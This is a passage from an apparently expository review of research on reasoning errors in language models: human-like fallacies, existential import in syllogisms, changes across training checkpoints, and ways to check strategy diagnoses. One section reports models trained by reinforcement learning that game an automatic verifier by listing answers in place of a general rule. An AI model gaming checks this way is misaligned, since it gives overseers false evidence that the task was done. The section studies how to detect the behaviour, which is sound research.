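2. The reasoner treats the second premise as an answer. Sally's king matches part of the first situation and nothing in the second, so the reasoner discards the second.
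3. Mary has an ace in the only situation left, so the reasoner concludes that she has one.

The mistake is in step 2, which discards a possibility too early. The reasoner could avoid it by first asking whether Sally might also have a king in the second situation. This splits that situation into one where she has a king and one where she doesn't. Sally now has a king in two of the three situations, and Mary has an ace in only one of those two. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that a reasoner who systematically asks such questions can reach only valid conclusions.

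The same steps often lead to correct answers. On this theory, a reasoner treats "if Mary has an ace, Sally has a king" as a choice between a situation in which Mary has an ace and Sally has a king and one in which Mary has no ace. A reasoner who then learns that Mary has an ace picks the first situation and validly concludes that Sally has a king.

In an experiment reported in *Illusory inferences* (Mascarenhas and Koralus, 2015), 120 people solved problems about a hand of cards. In one, they learned first that the hand held either an ace and a queen or a king and a ten, and then that it held a king. Across such problems, people drew the invalid conclusion (here, that the hand held a ten) 92% of the time. Another 120 people, who saw the premises in reverse order, did so 82% of the time. The theory predicts a drop because it is harder to treat a statement as an answer before the question has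 come up. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that the people who still made the mistake put the premises back in the usual order in their heads.

### 383 problems and 38 models

Richardson and colleagues generated their problems with PyETR, a program that calculates the theory's predictions. They started from simple argument patterns, changed them at random, and added premises until each problem had 4 to 11 basic statements. They kept only problems for which the theory predicts a definite but invalid conclusion. Templates then turned the problems into text about invented subjects such as alchemy, so the models could not have memorised them.

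In one problem, an astronomer knows that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded, as the theory predicts, that moon 2 is visible, but the premises also allow that only asteroid B is visible.

The prompt asked "What if anything follows?" and mentioned that perhaps nothing did. GPT-4.1-mini translated each answer into PyETR's notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether the answer followed logically and whether the theory endorsed it. Invalid answers that the theory endorsed counted as human-like fallacies, and the main measure was

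fallacy share = human-like fallacies / all invalid answers.

Across 38 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.360 (p = 0.0265) with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. Its correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.489 across the 19 models for which an estimate of that power was available. The share also rose significantly with the average score on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, but only nine models had a HELM score. The conference version, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports the same correlation with Arena scores under a more cautious title.

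The effect is small and uncertain. Arena scores account for about 13% of the variation in the share, and a 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.6. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the models were independent, and 22 of the 38 came from three developers.

The correlation between capability and correctness was only 0.004. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were valid, with individual models ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Richardson and colleagues call their finding an example of inverse scaling, in which a desirable property gets worse as models improve, but correctness did not decline with capability.

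They also count any statement that follows from the premises as correct, even a repeated premise, and they appear to accept "nothing follows" too. A model that always gave that answer would then be scored as correct on all 383 problems, so a weak but cautious model could outscore a strong one that attempted more interesting conclusions.

The models were also prompted to answer immediately, and reasoning-trained models could use at most 2,400 tokens to think. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The trend may not hold for newer models that can reason at length.

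### Reversing the premises

Richardson and colleagues also presented the problems with the premises in reverse order. They counted a fallacy as blocked if the model's answer became logically correct. Across models, reversal blocked between 20% and 88% of fallacies, with a median of 39%, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that models resemble people at a deeper level.

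However, counting only blocked fallacies, those that become correct answers when the premises are reversed, can make an order effect appear where there is none. Suppose a model has an even chance of committing the fallacy on each of 100 problems, in either order, and is otherwise correct. It commits about 50 fallacies in the original order, and reversing the premises blocks about 25 of them. This looks like a 50% reduction, but about 25 new fallacies appear among the other problems, so the total stays at about 50.

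The significance tests seem to leave out such new fallacies. For GPT-4.5, the reported statistic (z = 3.03) matches a comparison of the 25 original fallacies with the 8 that reversal did not block, each out of about 383 problems. In the paper's worked example, the reversed problem was also about a different subject, so the change in wording might have changed the answer. In the human experiment, which compared total rates, reversal removed only about a tenth of the fallacies.

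A better test would keep the wording fixed, sample each order several times and compare the total number of fallacies.

### What the share of errors measures

A model can have a higher fallacy share than another while committing fewer fallacies. Suppose one model makes 200 errors, of which the theory predicts 40, and a second makes 50, of which it predicts 20. The second model commits half as many fallacies, but its share is 40% rather than 20% because it makes only 30 other errors, compared with 160.

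*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), an earlier study, found something similar. It tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making, including some on which the theory predicts the right answer. The table shows the published percentages as numbers of problems.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 | 29 | 39 |
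| Fallacies predicted by the theory | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Other errors | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Fallacy share | 41% | 63% | 95% |

The number of fallacies nearly doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It rose by only one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the share of errors that were fallacies rose from 63% to 95% because almost all the other errors disappeared. The increase in fallacies depended on the question format. When asked whether the predicted conclusion followed, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 endorsed fallacies on 18%, 23% and 20% of the problems, and the differences were not significant.

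In the larger study, stronger models did not make fewer errors overall. If the number of errors stays the same and the share of errors that are fallacies rises, the number of fallacies should rise too. But Richardson and colleagues report no significant relation between Arena scores and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies.

Each model's fallacy count can be estimated from the reversal test's statistics, and these estimates rise with capability. The 19 models with the highest Arena scores averaged about 72 fallacies, and the other 19 about 46. Across all 38 models, the rank correlation between estimated counts and Arena scores is about 0.4. There were exceptions, such as the reasoning-trained o1-mini, which ranked sixth but apparently committed only two fallacies. The estimates are hard to reconcile with the reported lack of a relation between capability and number of fallacies,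 unless the two analyses counted fallacies differently, so it is unclear whether stronger models commit more of them.

The share of wrong answers that match the theory also depends on which problems a model gets wrong. Suppose that, for every model, 60% of wrong answers to short problems match, but only 10% of wrong answers to long problems do, because long problems offer more ways to go wrong. A weak model that misses 100 of each has a share of 35% (70 out of 200). A stronger one that misses 100 short problems and 20 long ones has a share of 52% (62 out of 120), even though the two models are equally likely to commit the fallacy when they get a problem of a given length wrong.

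A baseline for each problem would correct for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one to study shared errors on a science test. When comparing two models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. A study of fallacies could similarly estimate how often other models' wrong answers to each problem match the theory's predictions, then check whether stronger models exceed that rate.

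### Four explanations

Models may imitate fallacies in human writing. Richardson and colleagues suggest that developers increasingly train stronger models on reasoning written by people, which may contain the same fallacies. But without human answers to the 383 problems, "human-like" means only that an answer matches the theory's prediction. The theory is based on people's answers to simpler problems, and they might respond differently to a problem with five premises and 11 basic statements.

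Koralus and Wang-Maścianica propose that models and people share a question-and-answer procedure. Because its steps also produce many valid conclusions, a model could learn them from correct reasoning alone and then commit the fallacies without having seen any. If so, prompting the model to consider more alternatives should help. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this on problems where the models had committed fallacies, using a prompt to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the possibilities. With GPT-3.5, this prompt blocked 14 of 17 fallacies, compared with 4 for a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning. But it did no better than the simpler prompt with GPT-3 (4 of 8 for both) or GPT-4 (7 of 19, compared with 8).

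Even if a model shares a procedure with people, that procedure may not be the one the erotetic theory describes. Mental models theory also predicts the basic card fallacy, and *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* offers an account based on Bayesian confirmation theory, which studies when evidence supports a hypothesis. In the example with Mary and Sally, the king may make Mary's ace more probable without making it certain. A model that answered with whatever the premises supported would commit the same fallacy.

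Alternatively, stronger models may make fewer careless errors, such as misreading a premise, leaving tempting errors as a larger share of the total. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more in their wrong answers, which suggests that errors can become more concentrated on the same wrong answers in ordinary multiple-choice questions too. But a drop in careless errors fits the 2023 results better than the later ones, where stronger models made as many errors as weaker ones.

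The choice of problems may also contribute. The theory predicts a fallacy on every problem, so the study cannot show whether stronger models also follow the theory when it leads to the right answer. The researchers also did not choose problems to separate the theory from simpler heuristics. In the astronomy problem, "moon 2 is visible" is the only statement that appears twice, so a model that repeated the most frequent statement would give the predicted answer without treating any premise as a question.

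Studies that compare models with people do not show a consistent trend. Larger PaLM 2 models made confident errors on syllogisms that were more like people's, but larger Llama 2 models did not. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time overall. A Gemma model with 61% accuracy matched their answers best, while DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) matched them less well. Each question had only two options, so the study could not test whether the stronger models' remaining errors were more human-like.

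### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest addition would be publishing the number of fallacies, other errors and correct answers for each model and problem. If careless errors explain the trend, other errors should fall as capability rises, while fallacies on the same problems stay level or fall more slowly. Comparing the models' answers with human answers to the same problems would show whether more capable models choose the same wrong answers as people, including ones the theory does not predict.

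Researchers could test the theory against its rivals with conflict items, which are problems where they predict different answers. For instance, the theory's predicted conclusion could differ from the most frequent statement, or the theory could predict a valid conclusion where a simpler heuristic predicts an invalid one. The project page for HAILab's *Humans In Humans Out* links to an open-source generator that researchers could adapt to produce these items.

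Researchers would need to control the training data to distinguish imitation of human errors from a procedure learned from correct reasoning. They could train some copies of a small model only on valid arguments, and other copies on the same arguments mixed with human fallacies. If the first group committed the predicted fallacies on new problems, copying human mistakes could not be the cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a related experiment on 32 cognitive biases, which fine-tuned the same pretrained models several times with different random seeds and compared the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance. A similar design could show at which stage of training the fallacies arise.

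## How model size and training change the rule a model follows

Training can change which standard of validity a model applies, as well as how often it makes errors. Logicians use two standards, which differ on whether "all unicorns are hairy" implies that unicorns exist. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes that every term has at least one member (existential import), so "some unicorns are hairy" follows. In modern logic, which does not make this assumption, the statement means only that any unicorn is hairy. That is true even if there are no unicorns, so it does not follow that some unicorns are hairy.

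Traditional logic accepts 24 types of syllogism, counting each valid combination of premises and conclusion as a type. Nine of them depend on the assumption that a group they mention has members. One example is "all unicorns are hairy animals, all hairy animals are mammals, so some unicorns are mammals", which assumes that unicorns exist. Modern logic accepts only the other 15, so a model's answers to the nine are evidence of which standard it follows.

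The choice of standard also affects how researchers score the 64 premise pairs. Five of the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion need existential import, including "no artists are bakers, all bakers are chemists". If there are no bakers, both premises are true even if every chemist is an artist. A model that follows modern logic would answer "nothing follows", which most studies would count as an error. *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements* (2014) recommends stating existential import explicitly wherever an argument needs it, because not everyone assumes it.

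### A test with 24 types of syllogism

In January 2026, Zang, Ding and colleagues tested models on 9,600 arguments in *A Syllogistic Probe*. They created 200 sets of three terms and put each set into all 24 types of argument, in English and in Chinese. In half of the sets, the subject of the conclusion was something that does not exist.

They scored every answer by both standards. If *V* is the share of arguments a model accepts among the 15 undisputed types, and *T* the share it accepts among the nine disputed types, then

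traditional accuracy = (15*V* + 9*T*) / 24

modern accuracy = (15*V* + 9(1 − *T*)) / 24.

A model scores 100% and 62.5% if it follows traditional logic perfectly, and the reverse if it follows modern logic perfectly. The last two columns of the table come from solving these equations for *V* and *T*. All results are for English arguments about subjects that exist.

| Model | Traditional accuracy | Modern accuracy | Accepted, 15 undisputed types | Accepted, nine disputed types |
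|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 69.6% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 70.5% | 99% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 78.0% | 84.5% | 100% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3% | 56.9% | 56% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.9% | 62.5% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.5% | 65.7% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% | 100% | 83% |
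| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 matched the modern pattern exactly, in both languages and whether or not the subject existed.

### Rules that produce the same pattern

Qwen3-0.6B matched the traditional pattern exactly by calling every argument valid. All 24 types in the test are valid in traditional logic, so high accuracy by that standard doesn't show whether a model follows traditional logic or tends to call any argument valid.

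The atmosphere heuristic can produce the modern pattern, although always agreeing cannot. The heuristic allows a *some* or *some … not* conclusion only when a premise contains *some*. It therefore rules out all nine disputed types, which draw such conclusions from premises that contain only *all* and *no*, and it allows the conclusions of all 15 undisputed types. A model that accepted whatever the heuristic allows would score 62.5% and 100%, like GPT-5, without reasoning about whether anything exists.

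Two invalid arguments would separate these four rules:

| Rule | 15 undisputed types | Nine disputed types | All A are B, all C are B, so some A are C | All A are B, all C are B, so all A are C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "valid" | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Traditional logic | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Modern logic | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Atmosphere | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |

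Another test would add a premise such as "there are unicorns". This makes the unicorn argument valid in modern logic, while atmosphere still rules out its conclusion. Five of the nine disputed types need the subject of the conclusion to exist, three need the term that the premises share to exist, and one needs the conclusion's other term to exist. A model that follows modern logic should therefore change its answer only when the added premise is about the term that the argument needs.

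Some models followed neither standard consistently. In both logics, validity depends on an argument's form, so it should not matter whether the subject exists. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepted 3% of the disputed English arguments about real subjects and 96% of those about non-existent ones. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate ranged from 20% for real subjects in English to 84% for non-existent ones in Chinese. Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to imagine when the subject does not exist. That could explain a modest difference, but Gemini seems to apply a separate rule to each kind of subject.

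### Size and model family

Zang and colleagues report that modern accuracy rises with size in all three open model families, but only the Qwen family switches to modern logic. In Llama 3, modern accuracy rose from 56.9% in the 8B model to 62.5% in the 70B model because the larger model accepted nearly all of the undisputed types. It also accepted 98% of the disputed types, up from 41%, so it moved further from the modern standard despite its higher score.

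Size does not fully explain the switch in the Qwen family either. Without written reasoning, the conventional models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters accepted between 71% and 82% of the disputed arguments, with no clear trend. A 30-billion-parameter model with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, accepted 4%. Its design or training must explain why it differs from the 32-billion-parameter model. With written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 6% of the disputed arguments, compared with 33% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 41% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

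### Prompts, reasoning and imitation

The prompt also affects which rule a model follows. The figures above come from a prompt that began with a question about whether the three terms were empty sets. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode accepted 34% of the disputed arguments instead of 6%. The largest Qwen3 model, with thinking mode off, accepted 29% instead of 0.2%. Zang and colleagues give plain-prompt results only for open models, so GPT-5 might not follow the modern standard as strictly without that question.

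They attribute the effect of thinking to reinforcement learning. However, users can switch Qwen3-8B's thinking mode on or off, so the comparison seems to be between two ways of running the same trained network. If so, the difference between 71% and 6% shows the effect of written reasoning in that network, but not what its training would have done without written reasoning.

Zang and colleagues found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning was not enough to reproduce the effect. Qwen3-8B without thinking still accepted 68% of the disputed arguments. Qwen3-4B accepted only 52% of them, but its acceptance of the undisputed types also fell, to 58%, so it had mainly become less likely to answer "valid".

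*Distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's output, did not reliably pass on the modern standard. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 31% of the disputed arguments, while three models distilled from it accepted 89% to 99%. These models also differ from DeepSeek-R1 in size and original training, so distillation may not be the only reason for the gap.

Zang and colleagues also argue that a model switches more easily if its base version already leans towards modern logic. The base version of Qwen3-8B showed this leaning in English, where it accepted 84% of the undisputed arguments and 57% of the disputed ones. It showed almost no leaning in Chinese (96% and 95%), yet the later model in thinking mode still rejected most of the disputed Chinese arguments. The 30-billion-parameter base model showed almost no leaning in English (99% and 97%), yet its instruction-tuned version switched almost completely.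 These two cases suggest that a model can switch without a clear early leaning, although one may still help.

### Consistency near the switch

For each type, Zang and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same answer for all 100 sets of terms. Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-5 each did so on all 24 types, Qwen3-8B on only one, and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 18. Zang and colleagues interpret low consistency as a sign that a model is near the turning point between the two logics.

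This measure is very sensitive to slips. A model that slips on 1% of its answers will give 100 identical answers only 37% of the time. The two logics disagree on only nine types, but Qwen3-8B was inconsistent on 23. At least 14 of those were types that both logics accept, so switching between the two logics cannot explain most of its inconsistency.

Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with the plain prompt is a better example of an unsettled standard. It accepted every argument of the 15 undisputed types but gave mixed answers on each of the nine disputed types. Testing the same arguments repeatedly would show whether the mixed answers depend on the terms or vary from one attempt to the next.

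### Biases after instruction tuning

Comparisons between released models leave similar uncertainty about cognitive biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with tuned versions on three biases, including belief bias. It measured belief bias as how much more accurate a model was when belief supported the right answer than when the argument used invented words. For Mistral 7B, instruction tuning raised this difference from 0.01 to 0.26 on valid arguments and from 0.05 to 0.31 on invalid ones. The GPT-3 and T5 families showed similar or larger increases.

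A bias score near zero may only mean that a base model gives every argument the same answer. Accuracy and bias rose together in the GPT-3 family, so tuning may have led the models to consider the argument's content for the first time. Itzhak and colleagues also note that the companies used different tuning data and the GPT-3 versions may differ in more than their tuning.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a follow-up by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, found a different pattern in OLMo, an open model. After tuning, OLMo's score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while its score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. Both changes would occur if the tuned model labeled arguments with real words "invalid" more often, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable.

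The follow-up tuned OLMo and T5 on their own and each other's instruction data to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This is better evidence than a comparison of released models, although the main experiment used only two base models.

### Following one model through training

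Developers of some open models publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Researchers can test every checkpoint on the same items, which rules out differences between model families as an explanation for the results. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used this method to measure susceptibility to misleading cues. In three sizes of OLMo, the last training stage, which included reinforcement learning, increased susceptibility by 0.015 to 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in basic ability cannot explain the increase, because the test used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue both before and after that stage.

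*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in Olmo 3 7B after three successive stages of training. The total proportion of bias rose from 35.8% after training on example responses to 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

However, reinforcement learning does not always cause the main change. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted models of risky choice to checkpoints of Olmo 3's Instruct and Think versions. The two versions already differed after training on example responses, and the later training stages had no systematic effect.

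Olmo 3 would also suit a test of existential import, because some versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, also ran the Think versions with their written reasoning suppressed. Testing all these versions on the 24 types, with invalid controls, would show how much of any switch comes from training and how much from writing out the reasoning.

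### Answers that change between checkpoints

Total scores can hide many changes in individual answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* that training on reasoning raised one model's score on olympiad problems from 42.5% to 56.6%. Problems that the model solved before this training but not afterwards made up 9.2% of the whole test, so newly solved problems must have made up 23.3%.

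Some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the accuracy before training, *b* the accuracy after it and *k* the number of options. On the four-option GPQA test, the same model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.9%, and it lost 12.1% of the questions. The formula gives 13.6%, so guessing alone could account for all the losses.

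Chance also affects the results when researchers count the tasks solved across many checkpoints. In a run described in *Agentic-OPD* (2026), the final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of the 100 checkpoints. Requiring three successes removes some lucky answers, but a task that each checkpoint has a 5% chance of solving would still have an 88% chance of meeting that requirement.

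A real gain in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model has a new strategy. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, but the model's internal representation of errors did not detectably change. A model's dependence on written reasoning can also change during training. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), trained models still performed well without their written reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning helped them learn the task but mattered less afterward.

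### How a smooth average can hide a sudden switch

A model could switch from traditional to modern logic between two checkpoints with almost no change in its total score. Suppose it follows traditional logic at the earlier checkpoint and slips on 10% of the 64 premise pairs. At the later one it follows modern logic and slips on only 2%. By the traditional standard, its accuracy is 90% at the earlier checkpoint and

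(59 × 0.98 + 5 × 0.02) / 64 = 90.5%

at the later one. On the five pairs that need existential import, accuracy falls from 90% to 2%.

Several sudden improvements can also add up to a smooth curve. If ten equally common item types each jump from 0% to 100% at a different checkpoint, the average rises ten points per checkpoint. Plotting each type separately reveals the jumps only if the researcher has chosen the right types.

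Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups automatically in a small network that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped answer digits by how the network's error on them changed during training, the groups mostly matched the digits' positions in the sum, such as the hundreds place. No group isolated carrying, since at most about half the digits in any group involved a carry. They then split the changes in error by the direction in which the network's weights had moved, and this produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they tried it only on small models.

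Widely spaced checkpoints can cause the opposite problem by making a gradual change look sudden. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) searched for abrupt changes in grammatical accuracy using checkpoints that grew sparser as training went on. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) notes that sparse late checkpoints may make separate improvements appear simultaneous.

A model can also adopt a strategy and later drop it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network first learned to use examples in the prompt, then moved to a strategy that combined the prompt with what it had memorised. Testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the earlier strategy. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the network's behavior as a mixture of strategies whose proportions change during training. A strategy's share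 rises with how well it explains the training data and falls with its complexity. This account predicted the network's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to the network's weights.

Averaging over separate training runs can also hide a split between strategies. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other relies on word order. For "the cat that can swim does sleep", the English rule gives "does the cat that can swim sleep?", while a rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "can the cat that swim does sleep?"

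They trained 80 copies of each model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On conflict items, most three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. An average of 70% could come from models that each mix two rules, or from a group in which most models follow one rule and the rest follow the other.

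This is also a problem for comparisons of released models, because a developer usually releases only one training run of each size. If the rule a model learns can depend on chance, the differences between Qwen3's 8B, 14B and 32B models may be partly due to chance rather than size.

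## Testing whether the diagnosis is right

Every method described so far returns a diagnosis for almost any set of answers, even when the respondent's strategy is not among the candidates. A researcher can check a diagnosis in four ways, from weakest to strongest: simulate respondents with known strategies, train real networks to follow a known strategy, predict answers to new types of item, and look inside the model.

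### Simulated respondents

A recovery test runs the planned study on simulated respondents. The researcher writes each candidate strategy as a program with a slip rate, has it answer the same items as in the planned test, runs the whole analysis on the answers, and counts how often each strategy is identified correctly. A table of true strategies against recovered ones is called a *confusion matrix*. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a beginner's guide to this kind of modelling for psychologists.

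*Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, a study of human choices, simulated 200 participants for each of its models, using a wide range of settings. It then fitted every model to every simulated group. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports perfect recovery, meaning that each model was always selected for the data it had generated. Its best model also closely recovered two simulated quantities, with correlations of 0.948 and 0.996.

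Good recovery is easy if the candidates behave very differently. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, a study of brain responses to sounds, deliberately made its test harder by using settings at which the rival models' predictions correlated at about 0.93. A test of balance scale strategies should likewise include both the addition and torque strategies, which agree on most problems.

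A recovery test can also reveal that a quantity is not identifiable, as it would for the estimated shares of reasoning, memorisation and guessing.

A language model can also be the analyst. In *RevengeBench* (2026), coding agents tried to reconstruct a hidden program from its behavior. They recovered much of the behavior just by watching, though far from all of it. Being able to run experiments helped only the agents that could design informative ones and use the results.

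### When the true strategy is missing from the list

In the earlier latent class example, a general procedure gets each conflict item right with probability 0.95 and a heuristic with probability 0.10. With five conflict items and two equally common classes, the analysis classifies a respondent as using the general procedure if they get three or more right. The table adds two kinds of respondent that the analyst has not thought of.

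| True strategy | On the list? | Diagnosed as general procedure | Diagnosed as heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure, 95% right | Yes | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Heuristic, 10% right | Yes | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Guessing, 50% right | No | 50% | 50% |
| Large collection of heuristics, 86% right | No | 98% | 2% |

The analysis has to give every guesser one of the two labels, and in 69% of cases the posterior probability of that label would be above 98%. It would also give the label "general procedure" to 98% of the respondents that use a collection of heuristics. If nine in ten language models used such a collection and one in ten used a general procedure, only about 10% of the models labelled "general procedure" would actually use one. An ordinary recovery test would miss both problems because it would report only the first two rows, where the results look excellent.

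Adding guessing to the list lets the analysis identify 62.5% of guessers correctly, but its success rate for the heuristic falls from 99.1% to 91.9%, because a few lucky answers are now taken as a sign of guessing. A check of absolute fit would also detect a large group of guessers, just as it showed that no small set of classes fitted McClelland's balance scale network. It would be much less likely to detect the collection of heuristics, which gives nearly the same results as the general procedure on such a short test.

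### Models with a planted strategy

Simulated respondents satisfy the statistical model's assumptions, such as independent slips, because the researcher programmed them to. Real networks may violate those assumptions, so a stronger test is to give a network a known strategy and check whether the method identifies it.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests whether planted personality traits can be recovered. It gives one version of a model a persona, such as an interest in acquiring power, and compares its responses with the original model's on prompts covering 36 persona categories. An automatic procedure proposes and tests descriptions of the difference, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the planted trait. Scoring needs care because some traits are very similar, such as wanting to become popular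 and wanting a large following. Recovery tests of reasoning strategies have the same problem, since the atmosphere and matching strategies share at least one prediction on 48 of the 64 syllogism forms.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, came closer to planting a reasoning strategy. They asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". A model can cheat by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west"), and a checker that tests only whether the trains are labelled correctly will accept the list. To detect this, they applied each model's rule to the same trains under new names, which breaks a list of the old names but not a rule about red cars.

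Two identical copies of a model were trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The first was rewarded whenever its rule worked on the original trains, and the second only if its rule also worked after the renaming. Partway through training, the first copy began to produce lists, and the gap between its scores on the two checks kept growing. The second copy's gap stayed near zero, but this only weakly supports the method, because that copy had been rewarded for passing the same test that was used to measure the gap.

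Among released models, Helff and colleagues found no lists from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, but many from GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with reinforcement learning using automatic checks. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 lists were on the ten easiest levels of the task and 458 on the ten hardest, so a researcher who tested only easy items would have seen little sign of the shortcut.

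This diagnosis was unusually easy because the models had to write down their rule. For syllogisms, a researcher could fine-tune four copies of one model, each on the answers that a different strategy gives (atmosphere, matching, conversion or logic). A colleague would then try to work out from the answers of each copy which strategy it was trained on. The training should leave out some of the 64 forms, so that the copies cannot answer them all from memory.

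### Predicting answers to new types of item

The hardest case for diagnosis is a collection of heuristics so large that it is nearly always right. Suppose a general procedure slips on 5% of conflict items. A collection of heuristics covers 90% of them, meaning that some heuristic in it gives the right answer, and it also slips on 5% of those. On the uncovered tenth it is right only 5% of the time, by luck. Its overall accuracy is

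0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.

To tell 95% from 86% with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, a researcher needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(0.95 × 0.05) + 1.282√(0.86 × 0.14)) / (0.95 − 0.86)]² ≈ 80

conflict items. In practice, the researcher would reject the general procedure if the respondent missed eight or more of the 80. This would happen to a respondent with the general procedure about 5% of the time, and to one with the collection 89% of the time.

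On average, eight of the 80 items come from the uncovered tenth, and those eight account for the whole difference in accuracy. If every item came from that tenth, the expected accuracies would be 95% and 5%, and one item would be enough to meet the same standard. Even if the collection were right on half of the uncovered items, seven items would be enough.

Uncovered items are hard to find. Good candidates differ from familiar items in a way that would not matter to a general procedure, such as having longer chains of premises, larger numbers or renamed objects. New items of a familiar type are less useful. The Llama model that Bertolazzi and colleagues fine-tuned on syllogisms was almost always right on familiar forms with new words, and its weakness appeared only with extra premises.

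As heuristics are added to the collection, random testing needs many more items to distinguish it from the general procedure. If the collection covered 99% of conflict items instead of 90%, its accuracy would be 94.1%, and telling the two apart would take about 5,400 random items. On any fixed test, a large enough collection can match the procedure, because it can contain one rule per item ("if the question is this one, give that answer"). Accuracy on a fixed test therefore cannot prove that a respondent has a general procedure.

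Testing on random items can put an upper bound on the share of items that a collection leaves uncovered. If 1% of items are uncovered, the chance that 300 random items include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A respondent that makes no errors on 300 random items therefore probably has less than 1% uncovered, provided that it nearly always fails on uncovered items. The bound applies only to the kinds of item that the researcher sampled.

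The calculation of 80 items also assumes that the researcher knows the slip rate. A general procedure that slipped on 14% of items would be as accurate as the collection, so accuracy on random items could not distinguish the two, however many items the test contained. Repeating the missed items would help. If slips are independent, the general procedure would miss those items again 14% of the time, while the collection would miss them 66% of the time because most of its errors come from items that none of its heuristics cover. A general procedure can also fail repeatedly on the same items if they take many steps, so the researcher should check whether the repeated errors are on the longest problems.

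### Heuristics in a model's arithmetic

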